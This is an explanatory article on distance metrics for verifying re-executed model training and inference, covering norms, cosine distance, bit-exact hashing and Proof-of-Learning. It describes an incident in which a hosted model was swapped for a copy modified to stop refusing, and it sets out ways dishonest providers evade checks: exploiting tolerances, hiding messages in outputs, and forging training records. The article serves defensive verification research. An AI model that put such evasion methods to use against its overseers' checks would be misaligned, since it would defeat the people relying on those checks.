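# Distance metrics for comparing re-executed weights, activations and logits

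## What a verifier compares when it runs a model again

Re-execution means running a recorded computation again from the same inputs to check it. For neural networks, a provider trains or runs a model and hands over the result, and a verifier repeats some or all of the work and compares its own numbers with the provider's. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models round their results, and two correct runs often differ slightly, so a difference alone doesn't prove that the provider computed something else. The verifier has to distinguish this honest noise from a deliberate edit, meaning any change to the agreed computation. To do that, it needs a distance metric, which is a rule for measuring how far apart two results are.

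Someone who pays for a hosted model usually cannot see what ran. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO* that a provider can quietly save money by running a smaller model than the advertised one, or the right model at lower numerical precision. The provider may also be wrong about what it is serving. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes a recent case. The company hosts the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for paying customers, and for about 53 hours an intruder had replaced one deployment with a copy modified to stop refusing requests. The copy did as well as the original on two capability benchmarks, so a customer who asked ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the change. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the copy refused 1 out of 100, compared with 98 for the original.

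Prime Intellect does not log requests, so suppose a customer kept a prompt and its reply from those two days. Because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights under an open licence, a verifier with enough hardware can load the genuine model and feed it the same text. The verifier then has to decide which numbers to compare.

### Weights, activations, logits and tokens

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network and another 196 billion in a memory component, according to vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights, and the files listed in PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files* total roughly 15 GB.

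Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations, layer by layer. The full computation from input to output is called the forward pass. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and at each position every layer passes a vector of 4,096 activations to the next, according to the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. At the end, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step turns the logits into probabilities and picks the next token.

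| Object | Size in Llama 3.1 8B | What a comparison checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 8 billion numbers | the training |
| Activations | 4,096 numbers per layer, per position | the forward pass |
| Logits | 128,256 numbers per position | the output, before sampling |
| Tokens | one choice among 128,256 per position | the output, after sampling |

The sizes matter because the provider has to store or send whatever the verifier wants to compare. At two bytes per number, a 500-token reply produces about 128 MB of logits and 4 MB of last-layer activations. The tokens are the reply itself, so comparing them requires no extra data.

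To check training, the verifier loads a checkpoint the provider saved, runs the next few dozen steps on the same data and compares the resulting weights with the provider's. It repeats only a short stretch because separate training runs can produce different weights. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that two runs from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), three training runs of a one-billion-parameter model used the same starting weights, seed, code and settings, but their weights already differed after one step.

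Activations are more useful than weights for checking a model that is answering questions, because they come from the run itself. A provider can show the verifier the right wethe weights file and run a different one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that a provider serving a degraded model would still have to run the correct one to get the correct activations, and so would save nothing. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole forward pass. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and the client picks one block to recompute.

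A verifier cannot tell from activations where the text came from. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could write a reply by any means, run the correct model over the finished text and submit perfect activations. To check the sampling step, the verifier has to look at the tokens, and ideally know the random seed the provider used to choose them. But tokens are a coarse signal. In the same experiments, provider and verifier agreed on more than 98% of tokens in honest runs, and often on more than 95% when the provider's set-up had a small fault, so most positions carry no direct evidence of the fault.

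### Why honest runs disagree

Computers store most of these quantities as floating-point numbers, in which the exponent sets the power of two and the mantissa sets the digits within that power. The fp32 format has 23 mantissa bits, and bf16, which many deployed models use because it takes half the memory of fp32, has 7. The next bf16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, and this gap is called a "unit in the last place". *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows 1.00012 stored as about 1.00012004 in fp32 and as 1.0 in bf16.

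Rounding makes the order of a sum matter. One of Yuan and colleagues' examples is 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 in bf16:

- Add the small numbers first and they make about 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which lies just over halfway to the next bf16 number, so it rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Add 0.0016 to 1.0 first and the result rounds back down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0.

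Neither answer is a mistake. In fp32 the two orders give the same result here, but order can still affect other fp32 calculations. For example, the last bits of 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 change if the computer adds 0.2 before it subtracts 0.1.

A forward pass contains many such sums, and the order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on it), the number of requests in a batch and the number of GPUs sharing the model. *Vosti* (2026) describes how a server regroups requests as others arrive and finish, so the same prompt can meet a different order of addition each time. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input did not match the original output token for token. Special kernels can remove this variation on one kind of GPU, but their results still depend on the hardware's architecture, according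 to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

The differences between runs are usually tiny, but they can change which token is most likely when two are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Both runs always chose the most likely token, so their outputs differed from that word on, and comparing later positions would have been meaningless.

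To keep an early disagreement from changing later tokens, verifiers replay the provider's tokens instead of generating their own reply. They feed the model the prompt and the provider's full reply, then recompute every position in one pass. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the throughput is often three to five times that of ordinary generation, because the GPU can work on many positions at once.

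### Score, pooling and tolerance

A check needs a score for each item, a rule for combining the scores into one number, and a tolerance, which is the largest number the verifier will accept as noise from an honest run. People tend to conflate these three parts when they say that a metric "works".

The training check in *SciCheck* has all of them in plain view. Its item is a segment of 50 training steps. Write w for the weights at the start of the segment, w′ for the provider's weights at the end and ŵ for the verifier's weights at the end. The score is

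e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where the bars stand for the size of a vector. In words, it is the gap between the two results, relative to how far the verifier's weights moved. A provider that skipped the segment and submitted the starting weights again scores exactly 1. The pooling rule takes the largest score among ten randomly drawn segments. For the tolerance, the verifier re-runs segments of its own honest training and multiplies the largest error it finds by ten, with a small floor.

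That last choice mattered a good deal. On a small image classifier whose GPU operations were not exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run. One cheating provider stopped training 35 steps into a segment that the verifier later drew for checking. The score itself was sound, but the run passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance that time was 0.65.

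*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the Euclidean distance between two logit vectors as one score and the mean absolute difference between activations as another. Karvonen and colleagues score each token, usually average the scores over a batch, and set the tolerance from runs on trusted hardware.

They also showed the effect of pooling alone. They simulated a bug that, at 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked at random between the two most likely candidates. On the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mean score could not separate buggy batches from honest ones. When they kept the same token scores but set all except the most extreme to zero before averaging, the mean separated the batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

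Yao and colleagues compared a tolerance based on worst-case bounds, derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, with one based on the errors they measured across several types of GPU. For language models and similar networks, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Attackers who tuned their changes to stay within the worst-case bounds succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on one model, but they never succeeded against the measured tolerances.

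### Telling noise from edits

A useful score has to stay stable under honest noise and has to respond to deliberate edits. How large it is does not matter. Take two invented measures, each applied to five honest runs and five edited ones:

| | Honest runs | Edited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 40, 44, 47, 52, 58 | 45, 50, 55, 60, 66 |
| Measure B | 0.0010, 0.0011, 0.0012, 0.0013, 0.0014 | 0.0021, 0.0022, 0.0024, 0.0025, 0.0027 |

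Measure B is much better than measure A at separating honest runs from edited ones, even though the edit changes B by only about a thousandth and A by several whole units. With B, any tolerance between 0.0014 and 0.0021 accepts every honest run and rejects every edited one. No tolerance does that for A. With a tolerance of 58, the verifier misses three of the five edits, and with a tolerance of 44, it catches all five but wrongly rejects three honest runs.

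A verifier's false positive rate is the share of honest runs it rejects, which in the last example is three of five, or 60%. Because this rate depends on the tolerance, it is awkward for comparing measures, so researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") as well. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edited run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. For measure A, the edited run scores higher in 19 of the 25 possible pairs of an edited and an honest run, so the AUC is 0.76. For measure B it is 1. Multiplying all of a measure's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its AUC.

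Karvonen and colleagues measured, in logit units, how far each of the provider's tokens scored below the token the verifier would have picked. They compared honest runs with runs of a model quantized to 4 bits per weight. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 99th percentile of the finite scores was 0.00 for honest runs and 1.04 for the 4-bit model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 1.35 for the 4-bit model, but 2.26 for an honest run through a different inference library. A score of 1 is therefore alarming on the Llama model but unremarkable on the Qwen model if that library counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left the runs from that library out of their main honest baseline. That choice probably can't be derived from a metric, so someone has to decide which implementations are acceptable before "honest noise" has a definite meaning.

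A high AUC can also overstate how well a check works in practice. A verifier that examines 10,000 honest batches at a false positive rate of 1% will accuse honest providers a hundred times, so only low false positive rates matter in practice. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report a second AUC, on the same scale, that covers only false positive rates below 1%. With compressed activations from a single token, their check for 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B had an ordinary AUC of 0.991 but a restricted AUC of only 0.666. Adding a second token raised the restricted AUC to 0.985.

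An AUC depends on both the measure and the edit it is meant to detect. Nguyen and colleagues also tried detectors that read only summary statistics of a training run, with no re-execution. One of them scored 0.98 or higher at spotting corrupted training data on two of three networks. Against providers who had skipped part of the training and copied in old statistics, no detector scored above 0.56, which is close to chance. They tuned the statistical test to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, but with reference runs that they had not used for tuning, it rejected between 5.2% and 9.6% on average, depending on the network. Most of the excess came from one unusual reference run per network, and they suggest calibrating on several reference runs.

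## Demanding bit-for-bit equality instead of a distance

In the strictest comparison, the verifier accepts the provider's result only if every bit matches its own. The two sides can compare hashes instead of exchanging the full data. SHA-256, for example, turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. Identical data always give the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs that share one. For a 500-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-byte hash can replace 4 MB of last-layer activations.

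### The case against any tolerance

A tolerance lets a dishonest provider choose among results, because every result inside it passes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a provider that cheats wherever it is unlikely to get caught, such as a state that has signed a treaty limiting AI development. That provider could pick acceptable outputs that encode a hidden message, or slip undeclared requests into a batch and blame the changed numbers on rounding. Statistical checks can limit how much it hides but can't prevent it from hiding anything. Requiring bit-for-bit equality removes the provider's choice, because only one result passes.

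Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, found that even a very small tolerance can miss faults. The kernels multiply 8-bit integers and add the products exactly, then apply two scale factors and round to bf16, so two correct kernels can differ only in the scaling and rounding. Chen introduced five faults at that stage, such as cutting off digits instead of rounding to nearest, and replayed real activations from 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Whenever a fault changed the output, the largest change was exactly one gap between adjacent bf16 values. Correct kernels can also differ by one gap, so the tolerance must be at least that large to accept them, and a tolerance of one gap missed all five faults. A customer worried about being given a cheaper model may not care about errors this small, but a treaty inspector worried about hidden messages might.

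*EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifiable inference, adds the practical argument that an equality check settles a dispute over a result, whereas without reproducible bits the parties have to rely on probabilities.

Even so, an equality check catches an edit only if the edit changes at least one of the compared bits on an input that the verifier re-runs. Applying the scale factors in a different order, one of the faults Chen tested, changed the output in only 205 of 1,176 test cases.

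### Why batch size changes the bits

GPU computations are more repeatable than many people think. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) begins with a matrix multiplication that gives the same bits 1,000 times in a row. A language model's forward pass is usually just as repeatable if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. In practice, the set of requests keeps changing, so the batch size changes too.

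A matrix multiplication consists of many long sums. When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep all the GPU's cores busy, and each core can compute whole sums. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The lab multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by the same matrix twice, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because it adds products as large as a million that mostly cancel.

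A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. The lab replaced the kernels for the three operations that involve sums:

- Normalization rescales each activation vector. One core now handles the whole sum for a vector, even if that leaves other cores idle.
- Matrix multiplication now uses a single kernel configuration for all batch sizes.
- Attention combines information from earlier tokens, and with a long text the kernel has to split the sum to run at a reasonable speed. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

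To test the batch-invariant kernels, the lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. With ordinary kernels, it got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

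The lab also made its training and inference code agree bit for bit. The measured divergence between their token probabilities stayed at zero throughout a reinforcement-learning run, which is finer evidence than identical text alone.

### The cost in speed

The first version was slow. A server running Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies in its normal mode and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program, when it runs with its two faster attention libraries.

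An average can hide how much one request slows the others on a shared server. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran ten ordinary requests at a combined 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels and the total fell to 415. Their own system generates tokens with the fast kernels, replays them in short windows of a fixed shape, and returns to the last matching token if the replay produces a different one. More than half of requests never require this rollback.

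The speed objection has weakened since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, with minimal overhead. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to repeatable shapes to keep most of the faster kernels, and *Detent* (2026) reports near-normal speed after it stops the batch from influencing which kernel runs. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the serving program's batch-invariant mode is still in beta but supports NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. It previously required an NVIDIA H-series or B-series GPU.

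### Getting the same bits from different GPUs

Batch invariance doesn't make different kinds of GPU produce identical bits. They may run different kernels, and the circuits that multiply matrices round differently between generations. *BlockLock* (2026) therefore guarantees identical bits only within one deployment, and treats an A100 and an H100 as separate deployments. *Vosti* supports its guarantee with formal proofs, but these also apply only to a fixed model and configuration.

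Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, present RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that gives the same bits on different GPUs. In a matrix multiplication, each output is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute many outputs at once and in any order, but it adds the terms within each output one after another, always in the same sequence. It works only in fp32, because GPUs follow the floating-point standard more consistently there, and only on a single GPU. The extra running time, compared with PyTorch's usual fp32 kernels, depends heavily on the model and the GPU:

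| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

A provider that now serves its model in bf16 would also have to pay for the move to fp32.

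Requiring bit-for-bit equality lets a referee settle disputes mostly by comparing hashes. Suppose two providers train the same model and report different final hashes. The referee compares the hashes of their saved checkpoints to find the first training step where they differ, then compares the hashes of the operations within that step. The referee has to recompute at most one operation, and always accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest.

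Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, keep the ordinary kernels and remove the noise afterwards. The provider trains in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, which usually erases the difference between two GPUs. Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. So the provider keeps a log of rounding directions, and the verifier copies them in these cases.

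With the log, the final weights matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log took up about 20 MB per training step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for the image model, although the verifier needed only 20 to 25 of its entries per step. The log also gives a dishonest provider back a little freedom to alter the result, because if n values are borderline, the provider can choose among up to 2ⁿ sets of rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave the question for further study.

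Cankaya's approach requires no change to the provider's kernels. The provider records the GPU model, the exact weights, how it divided the model among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. When Cankaya held these fixed, unmodified vLLM gave identical log-probabilities in repeated runs, except for some integer-quantized models whose kernels add the cores' results to a shared total in whatever order the cores finish.

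A verifier without the right GPU can imitate that GPU's rounding in software. Cankaya's emulator runs on ordinary processors and matched all 71 million intermediate values compared in an attention block of Qwen3-4B. Emulation is slow, so the verifier would check a random sample of the provider's records. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96% chance of including at least one false record.

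### What the provider has to give up

Karvonen and colleagues agree that a verifier can check for equality when the model, the software and the device are all fixed. They doubt that real deployments will meet this condition, because providers mix GPU types and write custom kernels, and customers want to compare providers whose software differs.

Providers also have good reason to keep their GPU vendor's libraries, and Yao and colleagues object that deterministic replay discards them. On a matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B, Gond and colleagues measured up to 527 trillion operations per second with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and 194 trillion with Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernel. Cankaya's method keeps cuBLAS, but the verifier then needs the right version. Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9, two releases of NVIDIA's GPU software, changed nothing on an A100. Between 11.8 and 12.1,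 activations changed by 1–5%, measured as the norm of the difference divided by the norm of the activations.

Training is harder to reproduce bit for bit because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, more often uses kernels that add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. LMSYS got two identical reinforcement-learning runs of Qwen3-8B, but only after turning on deterministic settings in PyTorch and the training library Megatron, and switching to an older attention library.

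Changing the model can sometimes make different kernels agree. In Chen's 8-bit models, the disagreement came from multiplying by the scale factors. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent, so it adds no rounding error. When Chen rebuilt Qwen3-1.7B with every scale factor a power of two, two standard kernels agreed bit for bit in all 196 layers, up from 8. Across three model sizes, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. However, all of these tests ran on one type of GPU, and the method requires the provider to serve the rebuilt model.

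Requiring exact equality therefore seems practical where someone can dictate the software, for example under a treaty or a company's internal rules. A customer who checks several independent hosts of an open model usually cannot dictate what software the hosts run.

### Why a failed hash measures nothing

A hash comparison works only if the noise between honest runs is exactly zero. Hash functions are designed so that changing a single input bit changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. A difference of one rounding step in one activation therefore produces the same kind of mismatch as a different model. If every honest run and every edited run fails the check, all the scores are tied and the AUC is 0.5. The dispute procedure in *Verde* would also fail if two honest GPUs rounded differently, because it would stop at the first operation where their results differed.

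A mismatch may have a non-numerical cause. For example, the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, test runs that spanned two calendar days produced different outputs on different GPUs for up to 37.6% of prompts. Without the date change, the outputs would have matched.

Counting the values that differ isn't much better. The same work compared matrix multiplications in NVIDIA's fp32 kernels on three types of GPU. Whenever two GPUs produced different results, 88–99% of the output values differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. A different model would also change nearly all the values, so counting them would hardly distinguish a different model from a different GPU.

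Counting bits can even put errors in the wrong order, because the bits of a floating-point number are not equally important. Starting from 1.0 in bf16:

| New value | Bits that change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99609375, the next number down | 8 of 16 | 0.00390625 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 16 | 0.5 |
| −1.0 | 1 of 16 | 2 |

By this count, the smallest possible rounding step down from 1.0 is eight times as bad as reversing the number's sign.

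## Whole-vector measures: norms and cosine similarity

A verifier whose hardware differs from the provider's needs a score that grows with the size of the disagreement. The usual approach is to treat each result as one long vector and reduce the difference between the two to a single number. The vector can hold weights, activations, logits or gradients (how steeply the model's error changes with each weight). Engineers already do this when they move a model to new hardware or software. NVIDIA's *Comparison Functions* lets them set separate limits on an ℓ2 norm and on cosine similarity, and Modular's *Logit comparison* covers mean absolute error, cosine distance and a comparison of probabilities.

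### Three norms

Write d for the provider's vector minus the verifier's, with entries d₁ to dₙ. A norm measures the size of d:

- The ℓ1 norm, ‖d‖₁ = |d₁| + … + |dₙ|, adds up the absolute differences. Dividing it by n gives the mean absolute error.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖d‖₂ = √(d₁² + … + dₙ²), is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖d‖∞, is the largest absolute difference.

For d = (3, −4, 0), the three norms are 7, 5 and 4. They always satisfy

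‖d‖∞ ≤ ‖d‖₂ ≤ ‖d‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖d‖₂ ≤ n · ‖d‖∞.

How far apart they lie depends on how the difference spreads over the entries. Take two vectors of 10,000 entries:

| Difference | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry differs by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every entry differs by 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

If noise from an honest run looks like the second row and a deliberate edit looks like the first, the two have the same ℓ2 norm, and the honest run's ℓ1 norm is a hundred times larger. The inequalities are too loose to convert a tolerance for one norm into a useful tolerance for another. With 8 billion weights, √n is about 89,000, so two differences with the same ℓ2 norm can have ℓ1 norms that differ by that factor.

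A raw norm also depends on the units and the number of entries. A relative norm divides it by a reference size. AWS's documentation for its AI chips defines the relative ℓ2 error as the ℓ2 norm of the difference divided by the ℓ2 norm of the reference. A relative ℓ2 error of 0.01 means the difference vector is 1% as long as the reference vector. AWS defines the relative ℓ∞ error as the largest difference divided by the largest reference value.

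### The case for a single number

A norm that adds up every entry can detect an edit too small to see in any one of them. Suppose the honest noise in a vector of n = 1,000,000 entries is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and an edit moves each entry up or down at random by 0.1σ. The edit raises the squared ℓ2 norm from about 1,000,000σ² to 1,010,000σ². This increase is about seven times the typical variation between honest runs, which is √(2n)·σ², or about 1,400σ². The largest entry is usually near 5σ, and the edit changes it by less than it varies between honest runs.

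The ℓ2 norm is poor at detecting concentrated edits. Changing a single entry by 10σ adds about 100σ² to the squared norm, which the verifier can't distinguish from a variation of 1,400σ². The same edit roughly doubles the ℓ∞ norm.

The first result also assumes that σ is the same in every honest run. The widespread edit raises the norm by only 0.5%, so if one type of GPU is 1% noisier than another, the verifier cannot tell the edit from a change of GPU, however many entries it sums.

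Norms also take little compute. A computer can calculate any of the three in one pass while storing only a running total or maximum, and several GPUs can each handle part of the vector. The verifier needs no theory of how rounding errors spread through the network, because it can run the computation honestly a few times and record the largest distance. Norms work on data with any number of dimensions, which is why *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Frobenius norm, the ℓ2 norm of all the entries in a table of numbers.

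### Cosine distance

The cosine of the angle θ between vectors a and b is

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is also called cosine similarity, and cosine distance is 1 − cos θ. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones.

To relate it to the ℓ2 error, split the difference between a and b into a part along b and a part perpendicular to b, and let p be the length of the perpendicular part. For a small change, the angle in radians is about p/‖b‖₂. The cosine of a small angle is about 1 − θ²/2, so

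cosine distance ≈ ½ (p/‖b‖₂)².

A perpendicular change of 1% therefore gives a cosine distance of ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005, or a similarity of 0.99995. Because of the square, substantial errors look negligible:

| Perpendicular change | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9999995 |
| 1% | 0.99995 |
| 1.4% | 0.9999 |
| 5% | 0.99875 |
| 14% | 0.99 |

In Cankaya's tests, changing the CUDA version moved activations by 1–5%. A change of that size would leave the cosine similarity at 0.9987 or higher, which many people would read as agreement. Huawei's *Computation Accuracy Evaluation Indicators* recommends a cosine similarity above 0.99 and a relative Euclidean distance below 0.05. For changes perpendicular to the original vector, the cosine limit allows a relative distance of about 14%, almost three times the Euclidean limit.

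The squaring doesn't by itself make cosine distance worse at separating honest runs from edited ones. If the verifier first rescales both vectors to length 1, the squared ℓ2 distance between them is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the two measures put all runs in the same order and have the same AUC. The squaring can still cause errors if the verifier chooses a tolerance that only looks strict or keeps too few digits. A cosine similarity stored in fp32 rounds to exactly 1 when the perpendicular change is below about 0.024%, and one stored in bf16 does so below about 6%.

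Cosine distance ignores vector length. Multiplying a by any positive number scales the top and bottom of the formula equally, so the result doesn't change. Suppose a provider runs one step of plain gradient descent with half the agreed learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Its update points in the right direction but is half as long. The cosine distance between the provider's update and the verifier's is 0, but the relative ℓ2 error is 0.5.

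Rescaling also matters for logits. Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises the first token's probability from 67% to 87% without changing the vector's direction. Modular's *layer comparison* describes cosine similarity as "independent of magnitude" and reports the largest absolute and relative differences alongside it.

An exact formula shows what the relative ℓ2 error adds. If r is the length of a divided by the length of b, then

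(relative ℓ2 error)² = (r − 1)² + 2r × (cosine distance).

The first term measures the change in length and the second measures the change in direction. A verifier that records only the cosine distance does not detect changes in length.

### Proof-of-Learning

Norms became a test of training with Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They had two uses in mind. The owner of a stolen model could prove having trained it, and someone who pays others to train a model could check their work. The procedure has four steps:

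1. The provider saves the weights every k training steps. It also records the settings, the training examples in each batch and a signature of those examples, so that it can't swap the data later.
2. The verifier checks the starting weights. They must either pass a statistical test for random initial weights or come with a proof of their own.
3. The verifier measures the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. In each epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, it selects the few largest updates.
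4. For each selected update, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the recorded batches and measures the distance from its result to the provider's next checkpoint. It rejects the proof if any distance exceeds the tolerance δ.

To place δ, Jia and colleagues introduced a reference distance, d_ref. They trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and a different order of batches, and measured how far apart the final weights were. Honest errors should be far smaller than this, and the tolerance goes somewhere in between:

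largest honest error < δ < d_ref.

They tested the idea on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Training took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. The last three columns give the largest error as a fraction of the reference distance:

| Measure | Reference distance | Whole run repeated | Whole run, deterministic operations | One step repeated |
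|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 27,205 | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.001 |
| ℓ2 | 71.4 | 0.955 | 0.569 | 0.001 |
| ℓ∞ | 2.68 | 0.769 | 0.307 | 0.001 |
| Cosine distance | 0.83 | 0.914 | 0.46 | 0.000 |

The repeated run used the same initial weights and batches, yet it ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. PyTorch's deterministic operations roughly halved the error, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't reduce the error for ResNet-50, a larger classifier.

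By contrast, a single step produced errors of about a thousandth of the reference distance. Jia and colleagues explain the difference by modelling each step as the intended update plus a small random error. If these errors are independent, the uncertainty about the path grows in proportion to the number of steps. The verifier avoids most of this growth by restarting from the provider's own checkpoint each time. Checkpoints one epoch apart kept the error well below the reference distance, and many people already save their weights that often.

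The raw reference distances show why Jia and colleagues divide by them. For two independently trained ResNet-50 models, the ℓ1 distance was 189,093, about seven times the figure for ResNet-20, but the ℓ2 distance was 58.2, smaller than for ResNet-20. Which pair of models is further apart therefore depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ distance was the least stable, with a reported spread on ResNet-20 of 10% of its value, compared with 0.3% for ℓ2, presumably because a single weight determines the ℓ∞ distance.

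### Why distance from an unrelated model is a weak test

The reference distance works well for catching a thief who steals a finished model, briefly trains a fresh one, and joins the two records as if one run had produced both. Jia and colleagues found that the jump from the fresh model to the stolen one is about as long as the reference distance. Checking the largest update in each epoch finds this jump, while checking the same number of updates at random would find it with a probability of only 1 in 390.

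However, a small honest error relative to d_ref doesn't show that the verifier would notice a small edit, because an edit can be much larger than honest noise and still tiny compared with the distance between unrelated models. In another attack, Jia and colleagues took a finished model and worked backwards, solving for earlier weights that could have led to it. The forged ResNet-20 record had ℓ2 errors of 0.048 times the reference distance, roughly fifty times the error of an honest step. A tolerance of 0.1 would satisfy the rule and accept the forgery. On ResNet-50, the ℓ2 error was 0.016 and the cosine error rounded to zero.

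Jia and colleagues reply that working backwards takes at least as much compute as honest training, and that the forged starting weights fail the statistical test. That is a reasonable defence against a thief who wants to save money, but it doesn't strengthen the distance test itself, and someone who wants to plant a hidden behaviour may be willing to spend more.

Their suggested shortcut of setting δ to the average size of a few training updates is also risky. A provider that skips a segment and resubmits the old weights makes an error equal to the distance the weights would have moved. If that distance is smaller than δ, the provider passes. The verifier may not check the segment at all, because it checks the largest claimed updates first and a claimed update of zero comes last.

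Small permitted errors can also add up. Let u be the movement that the verifier gets when it re-runs a segment, and v the movement that the provider claims. The 2021 test requires ‖u − v‖ ≤ δ, and ‖u − v‖ is never larger than ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. So if u is shorter than δ/2, the provider can claim any v up to δ/2 long, in any direction, and still pass. With δ at 1% of the reference distance, a provider could place 200 evenly spaced checkpoints on a straight line from random starting weights to a stolen model and pass every check. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have since built records that pass the 2021 test with less computation than honest training requires.

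### What has replaced the 2021 rule

Recent methods compare an error with the noise expected from an honest run at that point in the computation, and some also compare it with the amount of training that took place. *SciCheck* divides the error by the amount of training. In the same notation, its score is ‖u − v‖ / ‖u‖, so shorter steps no longer help the provider. If the claimed movement is perpendicular to the genuine one, the score is at least 1, however small both movements are. A straight line towards an unrelated model would probably be nearly perpendicular to the genuine movement.

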